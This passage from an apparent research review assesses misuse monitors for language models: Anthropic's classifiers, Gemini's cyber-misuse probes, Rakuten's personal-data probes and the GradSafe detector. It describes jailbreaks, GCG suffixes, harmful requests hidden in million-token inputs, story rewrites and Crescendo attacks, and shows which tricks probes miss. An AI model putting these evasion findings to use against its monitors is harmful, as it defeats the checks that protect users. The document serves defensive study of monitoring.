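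| One classifier for both | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 |
| Two-stage text classifiers | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe and text classifier | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 |

The new system refused about a third less traffic than the separate classifiers in the first row, though slightly more than the two systems listed in between. It used about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage text classifiers.

The refusal rates also suggest that WildChat was a reasonable stand-in for Anthropic's traffic. The systems in the first two rows had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and both refused a smaller share of live traffic. The curated instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues used to set their threshold were a much worse stand-in for prompts from real users.

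The red-teaming partly addresses the caution in the 2025 post, because people attacked the new system itself for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight target questions. With so few vulnerabilities found, the apparent improvement could be luck. At the rate in the table's first row, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12% if each discovery were independent. Bounty programmes can also miss weaknesses. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage text classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

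### Generated and real data have not been compared directly

Real text had a large role in testing these systems and setting their thresholds, but a much smaller one in training them.

| Study | Main training data | Real text used for thresholds | Real text used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical-weapons version | Generated text and contractors' harmless data | WildChat | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
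| Cunningham and colleagues | 70,000 generated prompts | No single threshold | 2,500 red-team prompts |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Generated exchanges | WildChat | Red-team attacks and a month of live traffic |

The training data for the last system may not have been entirely synthetic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 7,000 test exchanges came only from red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train a classifier. This suggests that some classifiers were trained on exchanges from other red-teamers, though the paper doesn't say whether the probes were.

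None of the three studies trains the same probe once on generated data and once on labelled traffic. Sharma and colleagues came closest when they removed the generated harmless examples. They found that the contractors' pool was not enough by itself, but that pool isn't user traffic, and they tested text classifiers rather than probes. A direct test would train the same probe on each source, with the same number of examples and the same share of harmful ones, and compare catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate on live traffic.

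The results still support using generated data when the harm is rare and experts can describe it in advance, as with nuclear or chemical weapons. A list of forbidden subjects would probably work less well for harassment or stalking, where the same request can be harmful or innocent depending on who makes it.

Real traffic could still improve the harmless half of the training set, particularly for the scientists whose questions these systems flag too often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists two possible improvements: data closer to production traffic, and generated examples that target the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Kramár and colleagues already use production traffic for the Gemini probes, taking the training traffic from one Google product and the test traffic from another.

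## Real traffic, expert labels and synthetic dialogues combined: the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes to detect cyber misuse of Gemini 2.5 Flash, such as requests for help breaking into a database. The probes read the user's input but not the model's reply. Cyber misuse is hard for a probe to detect because attackers and defenders ask about the same weaknesses, and both sound a lot like ordinary programmers.

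### Where the examples came from

| Data | Source | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Random user traffic and data from Gemini's own training | 1,206 | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Short cyber prompts | Security experts | 1,928 | 483 | 918 |
| Multi-turn cyber dialogues | Synthetic | 41 | 80 | 320 |
| Ordinary long prompts | Real coding queries padded with public code | – | 202 | 812 |
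| Long attacks | Harmful requests inserted into public code | – | 429 | 1,718 |
| Known jailbreaks | Published disguises applied to the experts' attacks | – | 4,277 | 17,108 |
| Rewritten attacks | The experts' attacks, turned into stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 103 | 431 |

Each source has a different kind of label. Google removed personal details from the user traffic and treated it as harmless, apparently on the assumption that attacks are rare. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives. These hard negatives include requests to review code for vulnerabilities and questions from people on security training platforms. The multi-turn dialogues get their labels from how they were built. An attack starts with an innocent or ambiguous question and becomes openly malicious over several turns, while a hard negative develops similarly but never becomes malicious.

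The paper describes training on synthetic multi-turn hard negatives but doesn't list hard negatives separately in its training data. They are probably counted with the cyber prompts. The published error rates for multi-turn dialogues fit a test set of 259 attacks and 61 hard negatives, which add up to the 320 in the table.

Some of the test sets were also smaller than they appear in the table. Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data. Nearly all the published rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231, and those for short attacks are consistent with a set of 431.

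Training used traffic from one Google product, while validation and testing used traffic from another. Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation prompts unrelated to coding, then tested it on coding prompts, the harmless prompts that most resemble hacking. This is a harder test than ToxicChat's random split of one product's traffic. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts.

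### One total for nine error rates

The tests produce nine error rates: four false-positive rates on harmless data and five false-negative rates on attacks. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues combined the validation error rates into a weighted average:

total error = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

Here e_i is the error rate on dataset i and w_i is its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They then used the same formula on the test sets to compare methods.

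The weights account for the low base rate of attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on an ordinary dataset counts as much as ten extra points of misses on an attack dataset. At a base rate of 0.1%, one missed attack therefore counts about as much as 100 false alarms. Hard negatives, such as harmless security questions, have a low weight because Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag them occasionally.

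They didn't derive the weights from a measured base rate. At first they gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and they raised it to 5 when this led to extremely high miss rates. The two versions give quite different results for the selected probe:

| | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
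| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 9.96% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 7.67% | 2.41% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |
| Total error | 0.88% | 2.64% |

The totals in the last row aren't comparable, because each uses its own weights. A probe can also have a low total error and still miss most attacks of one kind. The probe with a total error of 0.88% misses more than two thirds of the rewritten attacks. With the original weights, an ordinary attention probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted classifier, both had a total error of 0.94%, but the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%. Their totals were the same because the probe had fewer false alarms.

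Raising the weight to 5 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The attention probe still missed 87.88% of long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 55.41%, yet the probe's total was slightly better, at 3.53% compared with 3.71%. The formula also gives each attack dataset the same weight, however common that kind of attack is, so an operator who mostly faces long attacks would need different weights.

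Another reason to treat the totals as approximate is that applying the formula to all nine published test rates gives about 4.2% for the selected probe instead of 2.64%, so some datasets are apparently counted differently. The individual error rates are more informative than the totals.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a short request in a very long one. To test this, Kramár and colleagues used Gemini to list public code repositories related to a query, then filled most of the available space with code from those repositories. They placed harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. They built the ordinary long prompts in a similar way, so the padding alone doesn't reveal the label. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

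Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to an attack and score +10 while the rest score −1. The mean is

(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

The same prompt without the attack would have a mean of −1, so no practical threshold can separate the two. But if the attack tokens are adjacent, the largest mean over any ten tokens is 10, no matter how much code surrounds them.

An attention probe can give the attack tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1 across the whole input. Suppose each attack token gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, the 100 attack tokens get about 94% of the total weight, and the probe's score is 9.4. In a 900,000-token prompt, they get only 1.6%, and the score is −0.82. Training on short prompts does little to teach the probe the much larger weights it would need for long ones.

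In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found a similar effect in 15 safety classifiers that read text directly. They hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The average share of harmful inputs the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85% to 67.5%. Dilution therefore causes most of the loss, though length also contributes.

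### Pooling rules for a million tokens

One way to avoid dilution is to use the highest token score. In Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe, a small network first transforms each activation, and several "heads" then score the result. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which later used MultiMax as a baseline, gives the formula

score = Σ_h max_j v_h·φ(x_j)

where x_j is the activation of token j, φ is the small network and v_h is the weight vector of head h. Each head contributes its highest score anywhere in the input. Adding harmless text can't lower that score, so it can't hide an attack by dilution.

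But taking the maximum over tokens also makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one in ten million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of causing a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance.

The selected probe instead calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. Harmless text outside a window can't dilute that window's average, and a single token with an unusual score has less influence than it would if the probe took the highest single-token score.

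| Method | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% |
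| Rolling-mean attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The EMA probe, the running-average method that Cunningham and colleagues used, caught nearly all long attacks but flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every attack but also flagged most of the harmless prompts. Among the probes in the table that were trained only on short inputs, only the rolling-mean probe has low error rates in all three columns.

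The probe missed seven of the 231 attacks in the test set (3.03%), so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The attacks were also all short, continuous requests. A ten-token window may not help much if someone spreads a request across many files so that no single passage looks harmful.

### Training on long inputs instead

An attention probe can handle long inputs if trained on them. When Kramár and colleagues added long examples to the training data, the miss rate fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, but training became 22 times as expensive. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out.

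The 1.34% figure may come from an easier test. In a set of 231 attacks, three misses would give 1.30% and four would give 1.73%, but 23 misses out of 1,718 would give 1.34%. There were 1,718 long test attacks before Kramár and colleagues removed those that overlapped with the short training data. If they tested this probe on the full set, most of the harmful requests had probably appeared in its training data, without the padding.

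The rolling-mean probe didn't need long training examples, but its developers used long validation data in setting its threshold and choosing among 100 versions that differed only in their random starting weights. Long examples had a larger role in the search for new designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, which were scored partly on their errors on long inputs. Its final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of ordinary long prompts.

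Pooling by the maximum isn't always better, as the high-stakes study found on much shorter texts. Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on public datasets using Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and found a median AUROC of 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe and 0.979 for the rolling-mean version. The training and test examples for each task came from the same dataset, so there was no shift in length for the rolling mean to correct.

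In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, maximum pooling had a larger lead over mean pooling when answers were longer. With the model Mistral-Nemo, its AUROC was 8.1 points higher for answers of up to 256 tokens and 12.1 points higher for answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Even the longer answers are much shorter than Gemini's longest inputs.

### Known jailbreaks

Kramár and colleagues created the jailbreak test by applying published attack methods to the experts' harmful prompts. One such method, GCG, searches for a string of seemingly meaningless text that, when added to a request, gets a model to comply. The test has 17,108 prompts, but they come from only a few hundred harmful requests, with about 40 variants of each.

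The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% of these prompts, and the selected probe missed 2.41%. The ordinary attention probe missed 2.40%, so the selected probe's new design wasn't needed for this improvement. The EMA version of the linear probe missed 2.95%. It flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 1.05% for the mean-pooled version, so a lower threshold for short traffic doesn't explain its lower miss rate. However, the EMA probe did much worse on multi-turn hard negatives, flagging 75.41% of them.

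Dilution can also explain much of this result. Many known jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and add text around it. The added text lowers the mean score, but a probe that relies on a few high-scoring tokens can still detect the request. No training category consists of jailbreaks, so these probes apparently learned enough from plain attacks to recognise many disguised ones.

### Attacks rewritten as stories

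The selected probe did much worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed 42.46% of them, close to the ordinary attention probe's 43.39%. Rewriting can replace the wording of the original request, so the story may contain no short passage that resembles the attacks in the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, missed 20.65%.

Rewriting a request can also remove the harm, in which case the monitor is right not to flag it. Kramár and colleagues therefore used an automated judge to compare Gemini's answer to the rewritten request with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. They counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and the first answer was at least as harmful as the second.

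The paper calls this dataset "adaptive red teaming", but the final version involves no adaptation to the probe. Kramár and colleagues first gave the attacking model ten turns and told it after each turn whether its attempt had worked. They compared this with repeating the first turn ten times without feedback. If the first turn succeeds in M of N trials, the chance of at least one success in T independent attempts is

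P = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T

A request that succeeds in 4 of 20 first attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Across 100 requests, repeating the first turn worked better than using feedback, so the researchers kept only the single rewrite. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate per attempt from 20% to 26%.

Real attackers can also try again, so a probe's miss rate on single attempts understates the risk from a persistent one. People who study a particular probe might find better attacks than a model that rewrites each request once. Anthropic's red-teaming of its later classifiers was a stronger test in this respect.

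Training a probe with a rolling mean but scoring new prompts with MultiMax roughly halved the share of rewritten attacks it missed, to 22.97%. The share of ordinary long prompts it flagged rose from 1.23% to 1.85%, and the share of short hard negatives it flagged rose from 6.71% to 12.75%. Kramár and colleagues didn't select this probe because its results varied much more between training runs.

Google can also send cases to a prompted Gemini model when their probe scores fall between two thresholds. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower total error than using either the probe or Flash alone, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

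### Better data or a better probe?

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and diverse training data to work well on different kinds of input. Their experiments support the claim about architecture much better than the claim about data. Nearly all the probes trained on the same short examples, so the large differences on long attacks must come from the probes themselves. For a typical training run, replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with the best architecture lowered the total error from 6.4% to 2.5%. Choosing the best of 100 runs usually lowered a given architecture's error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

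Neither the main experiments nor the appendices separate the effect of data diversity from that of architecture. The appendices vary the weights in the total error, the prompts for the Gemini classifiers and the model on which the probes run. No experiment keeps the probe fixed and removes the user traffic, the experts' prompts or the synthetic dialogues. We therefore can't tell from the results how much each source contributed, or whether a fully synthetic training set of the same size would have done worse.

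The only direct comparison of training data is between attention probes with the same architecture, trained with and without long examples. Besides catching more long attacks, the probe trained with them missed fewer multi-turn attacks (29.34% instead of 35.91%) and fewer rewritten ones (35.50% instead of 43.39%), but it missed slightly more known jailbreaks (3.33% instead of 2.40%). Because this comparison mostly concerns the length of the examples, a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend money on more user traffic, more expert labels or more generated dialogues.

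Ronchetti's *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tested the effects of data and pooling separately for a related detector. The detector stores activations for 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, then scores a new prompt by the labels of the stored examples it most resembles. With short stored examples, its average AUROC on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens was only 0.554. Using longer stored examples for long prompts raised it to 0.722. Ronchetti then divided each prompt into 256-token windows and averaged the two highest window scores, which raised AUROC to 0.828. The longer examples produced the larger gain, but the windows were added second and might have produced a larger gain if added first. The prompts were also only a few thousand tokens long, far shorter than Google's.

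More varied training examples can improve a probe substantially even when its architecture stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes deception probes that had an AUROC above 0.998 on text like their training data but failed when the style changed. After training on several styles, the probes reached 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles. Adding attacks rewritten as stories, which Google's training data did not include as a category, might help in a similar way. Multi-turn dialogues are another obvious place to add variety, since the training set had only 41 of them and the selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

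## Trained on synthetic text, tested on production messages: Rakuten's personal-data probes

Google could use real traffic for the harmless part of its training data, but Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, did not want probes trained on any of its users' real messages. Rakuten's probes detect personal data, such as names and phone numbers, so their results are only indirect evidence about harm probes. A phone number is usually easy to recognise from a few words, whereas whether a security question is harmful may depend on the rest of the conversation. The work is still relevant because the developers trained the probes on synthetic text and then measured their performance on production messages, which few studies of harm probes do.

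The probes are meant to find personal data in messages on Rakuten's AI agent platform, where users write in English and Japanese, so that Rakuten can remove it before processing the messages further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report written with Rakuten, describes how the two companies built and tested the probes. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it offers a platform for inspecting models and monitoring them in production. The production messages aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the most important test.

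### A second model that labels each token

Google's probes use activations from the same Gemini model that answers the user. Rakuten's use activations from a "sidecar", a smaller model that runs alongside the main one, in this case Llama 3.1 8B. An operator can use a sidecar even without access to the main model's activations, but this takes extra compute because Rakuten has to run Llama on every message.

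Goodfire split the text into pieces of up to 128 tokens and took the activations after layer 12. A classifier then labelled each token as personal name, address, phone number, email address or none, so the probes don't need a pooling rule.

Short pieces also help because activations tend to get larger as the context grows, and can then fall outside the range in the training data of a probe trained on short text. For harm probes, however, a 128-token piece (about 100 English words) would often leave out the context that makes a request harmful.

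### What a sparse autoencoder does

Goodfire trained some probes directly on the activations, which are lists of 4,096 numbers. For others, it first rewrote each activation with a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that describes the activation using a small number of active features. In simplified form, the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc h)

ĥ = W_dec z

where h is the activation and z is a list of 32,768 feature values. TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, W_dec, tries to rebuild the activation from the few features that remain, and training adjusts both matrices to bring ĥ close to h. Since only a few features can be active at once, each one has to capture something that recurs in many texts.

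In an invented example, the token "Tanaka" at the end of a message might activate a feature for Japanese surnames at 6.1 and one for signing off a letter at 2.3, with nearly all other features at zero. A probe can learn that the surname feature indicates personal data and ignore the sign-off feature.

Training an autoencoder requires no labels, so Goodfire could use general English and Japanese web text. It then froze the autoencoder and trained the classifier on labelled synthetic messages. The features therefore reflect much more varied writing than the labelled examples do. This could help with real messages, because the synthetic examples only have to teach the classifier which existing features matter. The classifier could still learn shortcuts, though. If names in the synthetic messages mostly appear in polite sign-offs, it might also rely on the sign-off feature.

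The autoencoder adds little computation to the sidecar. Its encoder performs 4,096 × 32,768 multiplications per token, or about 134 million, which is less than 2% of the roughly 8 billion in a full pass through Llama.

### The classifiers being compared

The best classifier for the sparse features was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. For the raw activations it was XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, the usual method for a linear probe, and reports results for a random forest on raw activations for comparison.

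Decision trees suit sparse features better than raw activations because a tree compares one number at a time with a cut-off. A single sparse feature can stand for "surname", but in raw activations the same concept usually corresponds to a direction that involves many numbers. A tree needs many cut-offs just to approximate that direction, while logistic regression can represent it exactly. If Goodfire picked the best classifiers by their results on synthetic data, a linear probe on raw activations might still have done better in production.

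The comparison also included attention probes, trained on both kinds of input, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which reads the text directly. Only the attention probes used class weights, set to one over the square root of each class's frequency. If 1% of tokens are parts of names, each of those tokens gets a weight of 10. Such weighting usually makes a probe flag rare classes more often, so it should have helped the attention probes find more personal data.

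### Three test sets

Goodfire tested the methods on data that differed from the training set to increasing degrees:

| Test set | Source of the text | Format and mix of personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Language model | Same as in training |
| Adjusted synthetic | Language model | Part as in training, part closer to production |
| Production | Rakuten's users | More varied formats and lengths, different mix |

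The adjusted set helps to separate two possible causes of poor performance. If a probe does badly on it, the cause is probably the new format or the mix of classes. If the probe does well on it but badly in production, the cause is probably some other feature of real messages. The set only partly separates these causes because it still includes examples like those used in training.

Overall recall depends on the mix of personal data in the test set. Suppose a probe finds 99% of email addresses and 90% of postal addresses. If the test data contains equal numbers of each, recall is 94.5%. If nine out of ten are postal addresses, recall falls to 90.9%, although the probe is no worse at finding either kind. Recall could therefore drop between synthetic and production data because the mix differs, even if people write the same way in both.

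### Results on production messages

The random forest on sparse features had higher recall than the activation probes and all the attention probes. Its advantage over the activation probes was particularly large on production messages, because their recall fell much more than the random forest's between synthetic and real data. The attention probes' recall fell less than the activation probes' did.

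One of the weaker attention probes also used sparse features, so the features alone can't explain the random forest's success, and the choice of classifier must matter too. Testing a plain linear probe on both kinds of input at every stage would have made the experiment easier to interpret.

Fine-tuned DeBERTa did as well as the random forest on exact matches and had higher recall on partial matches. Goodfire counted an exact match when a method marked all the tokens in a piece of personal data, such as a name or address, and no others. It counted a partial match when the method marked at least half of those tokens as any kind of personal data. The random forest therefore more often missed a piece of personal data entirely or marked fewer than half of its tokens.

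Neither measure fully captures what a privacy filter has to do. A filter can get a partial match while leaving half a phone number visible, or miss an exact match because it hid the whole number plus one extra word. The partial match is probably the better analogy for harm probes, because an operator mainly wants to know whether a message contains something harmful and can tolerate errors about where the harmful part starts and ends. The ordinary text classifier did better than the probes on this measure.

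Goodfire concentrated on recall because it considered missed personal data the most serious error. A false alarm from a personal-data probe causes an unnecessary deletion, which may make a message harder to understand, but a false alarm from a harm probe can block a user's request. The method with the best recall for Rakuten might therefore be a poor choice for a harm monitor unless it also has few false alarms.

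The production test shows which methods performed best after training on synthetic data, but not how much better the probes would be with real training data, which Rakuten avoided to protect its users' privacy. None of the methods was trained on labelled production messages, so there is no equivalent of Checkervarty's comparison between real and generated examples.

### Probes compared with prompted models

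Goodfire also compared its best probe with language models that it prompted to find personal data. The probe had an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model, used as a prompted judge, had 51%. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 96% requires recall of at least

0.96 / (2 − 0.96) ≈ 92%

The researchers take the gap between 51% and 96% as evidence that a model's activations can contain information that is hard to obtain by prompting. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, whereas the judge had only instructions. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, which is much smaller than Llama, did at least as well as the probe, so much of the gain could come from training on the task.

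The report estimates that the probe performs comparably to GPT-5 Mini at a tenth of the cost and to Claude Opus 4.1 at a five-hundredth of the cost. Goodfire's customer page gives the low end of the saving as 15 times rather than ten. These savings aren't a reason to prefer sparse features to raw activations, because probes on either need the same sidecar. DeBERTa would presumably cost less than the probes.

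Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some cases. Its main argument for probes is that an operator who already runs a sidecar can add a probe for a new kind of data with very little overhead and without affecting the existing probes. With fine-tuning, the operator must either train the classifier further, which can make it worse at its old tasks, or run a second classifier beside it. The argument would also apply to a company that wants to monitor many kinds of harm. Rakuten chose the sparse-feature probes for its agents, and Goodfire describes this as the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's guardrails.

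### Japanese and English

Sparse features did better than raw activations on Japanese text and on the two languages combined, but not on English alone. Goodfire made this comparison on text like the training data, so it doesn't show whether the advantage in production came mostly from Japanese messages.

Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese, so its raw activations may represent Japanese names and addresses less clearly, which would leave more room for the autoencoder to help. But Goodfire used a different autoencoder for each language setting. For Japanese it also used a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, while the other results came from the base model. The difference between languages could therefore come partly from the models.

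### Training with wrong labels

Goodfire tested how labelling errors affected the probes by corrupting between 1% and 50% of the training data. It relabelled random personal-data tokens as another kind of personal data, so part of a name might be labelled as a phone number. Probes trained on sparse features generally did better than those trained on raw activations at all levels of corruption, even on English text.

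The English result may again depend on the classifier. Goodfire used random forests on both kinds of input for the English probes, although XGBoost had been the best classifier for raw activations. Only the Japanese activation probe used XGBoost.

These errors are also milder than the ones that developers of harm probes worry about, because the corrupted tokens were still labelled as some kind of personal data. In a harm dataset, the equivalent would be labelling a request for malware as a request for weapons, which makes no difference to a probe that only separates harmful from harmless. Labelling the request as harmless would be a more serious error.

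Random errors are also easier to overcome than systematic ones. Suppose half the name tokens have wrong labels, spread evenly across the other three kinds of personal data. Each wrong label then applies to about 17% of the tokens, so "name" is still by far the most common label, and a classifier can learn it with enough examples. But a classifier can't learn that attacks of a certain style are harmful if an old filter has labelled nearly all of them as harmless.

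### Why other studies found the opposite

The result surprised Goodfire's researchers, because most earlier studies they cite had found no advantage for sparse features. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes on sparse features usually did no better than probes on raw activations. Smith and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found that sparse features did worse on data unlike the training set. Their task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, which is much closer to a harm probe's job than finding phone numbers.

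Goodfire's staff have acknowledged similar problems. According to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, sparse features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Deng also co-wrote the Rakuten report.

One of the report's four possible explanations for the disagreement is that the change from synthetic to real messages was larger than the changes in earlier studies. If so, sparse features might help harm probes that face a similar change, but testing this directly would require labelled harmful traffic.

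Another possible explanation is the size of the autoencoder. Goodfire's had eight features for each number in the activation, while most earlier ones had 32. In a larger autoencoder, a general feature for surnames might split into separate features for surnames in business letters, news stories and online orders. A probe trained only on generated business letters would then learn to use the first and miss names elsewhere. Goodfire's Japanese autoencoder also had 32 features per number and still did better than raw activations, but only on data like the training set, so this result doesn't show whether size affects how well probes work on other kinds of text.

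In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay published by Goodfire, Cammarata questions whether researchers need autoencoders. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons in modern models are understandable without them. The essay is about understanding models rather than training probes, but it suggests another comparison that the Rakuten experiment lacked, with a classifier trained directly on neurons.

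Goodfire's third explanation is that its data included Japanese, while the earlier studies used only English. The fourth is that its probes label single tokens, whereas Kantamneni, Smith and their colleagues classified whole prompts using the highest value of each feature. Most harm probes also classify whole prompts or conversations, so if this explanation is right, the Rakuten result may not carry over to them.

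Classifying whole texts doesn't always remove the advantage of sparse features. Tillman and Mossing also took the highest value of each sparse feature across a text, and the resulting probes did better than probes on raw activations. Goodfire's experiments changed several of these conditions at once, so they can't show which one made the difference for Rakuten.

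## Setting the alarm threshold on synthetic or real benign conversations

Rakuten trained its probes on synthetic text. A developer can also use synthetic text to set the score that triggers an alarm. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme failure of this method, in which a detector flagged nine out of ten harmless real conversations.

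That detector, GradSafe, uses gradients, so it is not an activation probe. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how small changes to the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024). The resulting gradients point in similar directions for different unsafe prompts, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches the average for a few known unsafe ones. The lesson about harmless data may still apply to probes, because developers also set a probe's threshold on a sample of harmless text.

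### The same detector on two harmless sets

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored every run of up to three consecutive user messages, ignoring the model's replies, and used the highest of these scores for the whole conversation. The attacks were 537 multi-message jailbreaks written by people.

For comparison, they used two sets of harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the first, 183 conversations about everyday topics such as cooking and travel. The second was a sample of 2,000 WildChat conversations with about as many user messages as the attacks. In both columns below, the threshold comes from the synthetic set.

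| | Synthetic | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, three-message windows | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 8.74% | 90.85% |
| AUROC, all user messages scored together | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 15.30% | 90.65% |

With three-message windows, the detector flagged 16 of the 183 synthetic conversations and about 1,817 of the 2,000 real ones.

The method of choosing the threshold made this result worse. Sheta and colleagues used the threshold with the highest F1 on the 537 attacks and 183 synthetic conversations. Attacks made up about three quarters of that mix, so a low threshold that caught nearly all of them scored well despite its false alarms. It caught about 525 of the 537, judging by the published figures. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would have been higher and flagged fewer real conversations, though the study doesn't report how many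 fewer.

Neither moving the threshold nor correcting for class balance can reverse the fall in AUROC. At a threshold that flags 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector catches only 40% of the attacks. Scoring each message separately raises this to 51%, probably because harmless messages in a longer window dilute the signal, as they do in Gemini's very long inputs.

### Other differences between the two sets

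The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly with only two turns, and a longer conversation has more chances to cross the threshold because its score is that of its highest-scoring window. But the number of messages can't explain most of the gap. Of the WildChat conversations, 740 had only two or three user messages. Even if the detector flagged all 1,260 longer ones, it must have flagged at least 557 of these 740, or 75%, to reach the total of 1,817. Message length might explain more of the gap. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 296 tokens per user message, but Sheta and colleagues don't report a figure for the synthetic set.

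Some of the "harmless" WildChat conversations were probably harmful. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates in a manual check and kept them, reasoning that real traffic contains such text. Even if a quarter of the sample (500 conversations) was harmful and the detector flagged all of it, the detector would still have flagged 1,317 of the other 1,500 conversations, or 88%. If those 500 scored like the attacks, removing them would raise AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.85, still far below 0.98. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak markers hardly changed their false-positive rates.

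Language may also have contributed. Almost half of WildChat's messages are not in English, and Sheta and colleagues don't mention filtering by language. The remaining differences are in subject and tone. The synthetic conversations were polished and stayed on topic, while the real ones included role-play and emotionally intense discussions. To measure how much realism itself matters, someone would have to generate harmless conversations with the same lengths, languages and subjects as the real ones.

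### A different attack and a different model

GradSafe did even worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the target model to a harmful answer. Sheta and colleagues compared 149 successful Crescendo attacks with the same WildChat conversations. AUROC was 0.50 (chance) for single messages and 0.31 for three-message windows, so no threshold would have worked. They suggest that Crescendo's neutral, formal questions look harmless and that the harm mostly appears in the model's replies, which GradSafe doesn't read.

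On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the detector could barely tell even the human-written attacks apart from WildChat conversations, with AUROC between 0.55 and 0.59. The threshold chosen on Llama and the synthetic conversations, 0.0205, flagged between 39% and 83% of WildChat, depending on the window size. Xie and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.25 on Llama-2. The same score can evidently mean quite different things on different models.

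### Linear probes have the same problem

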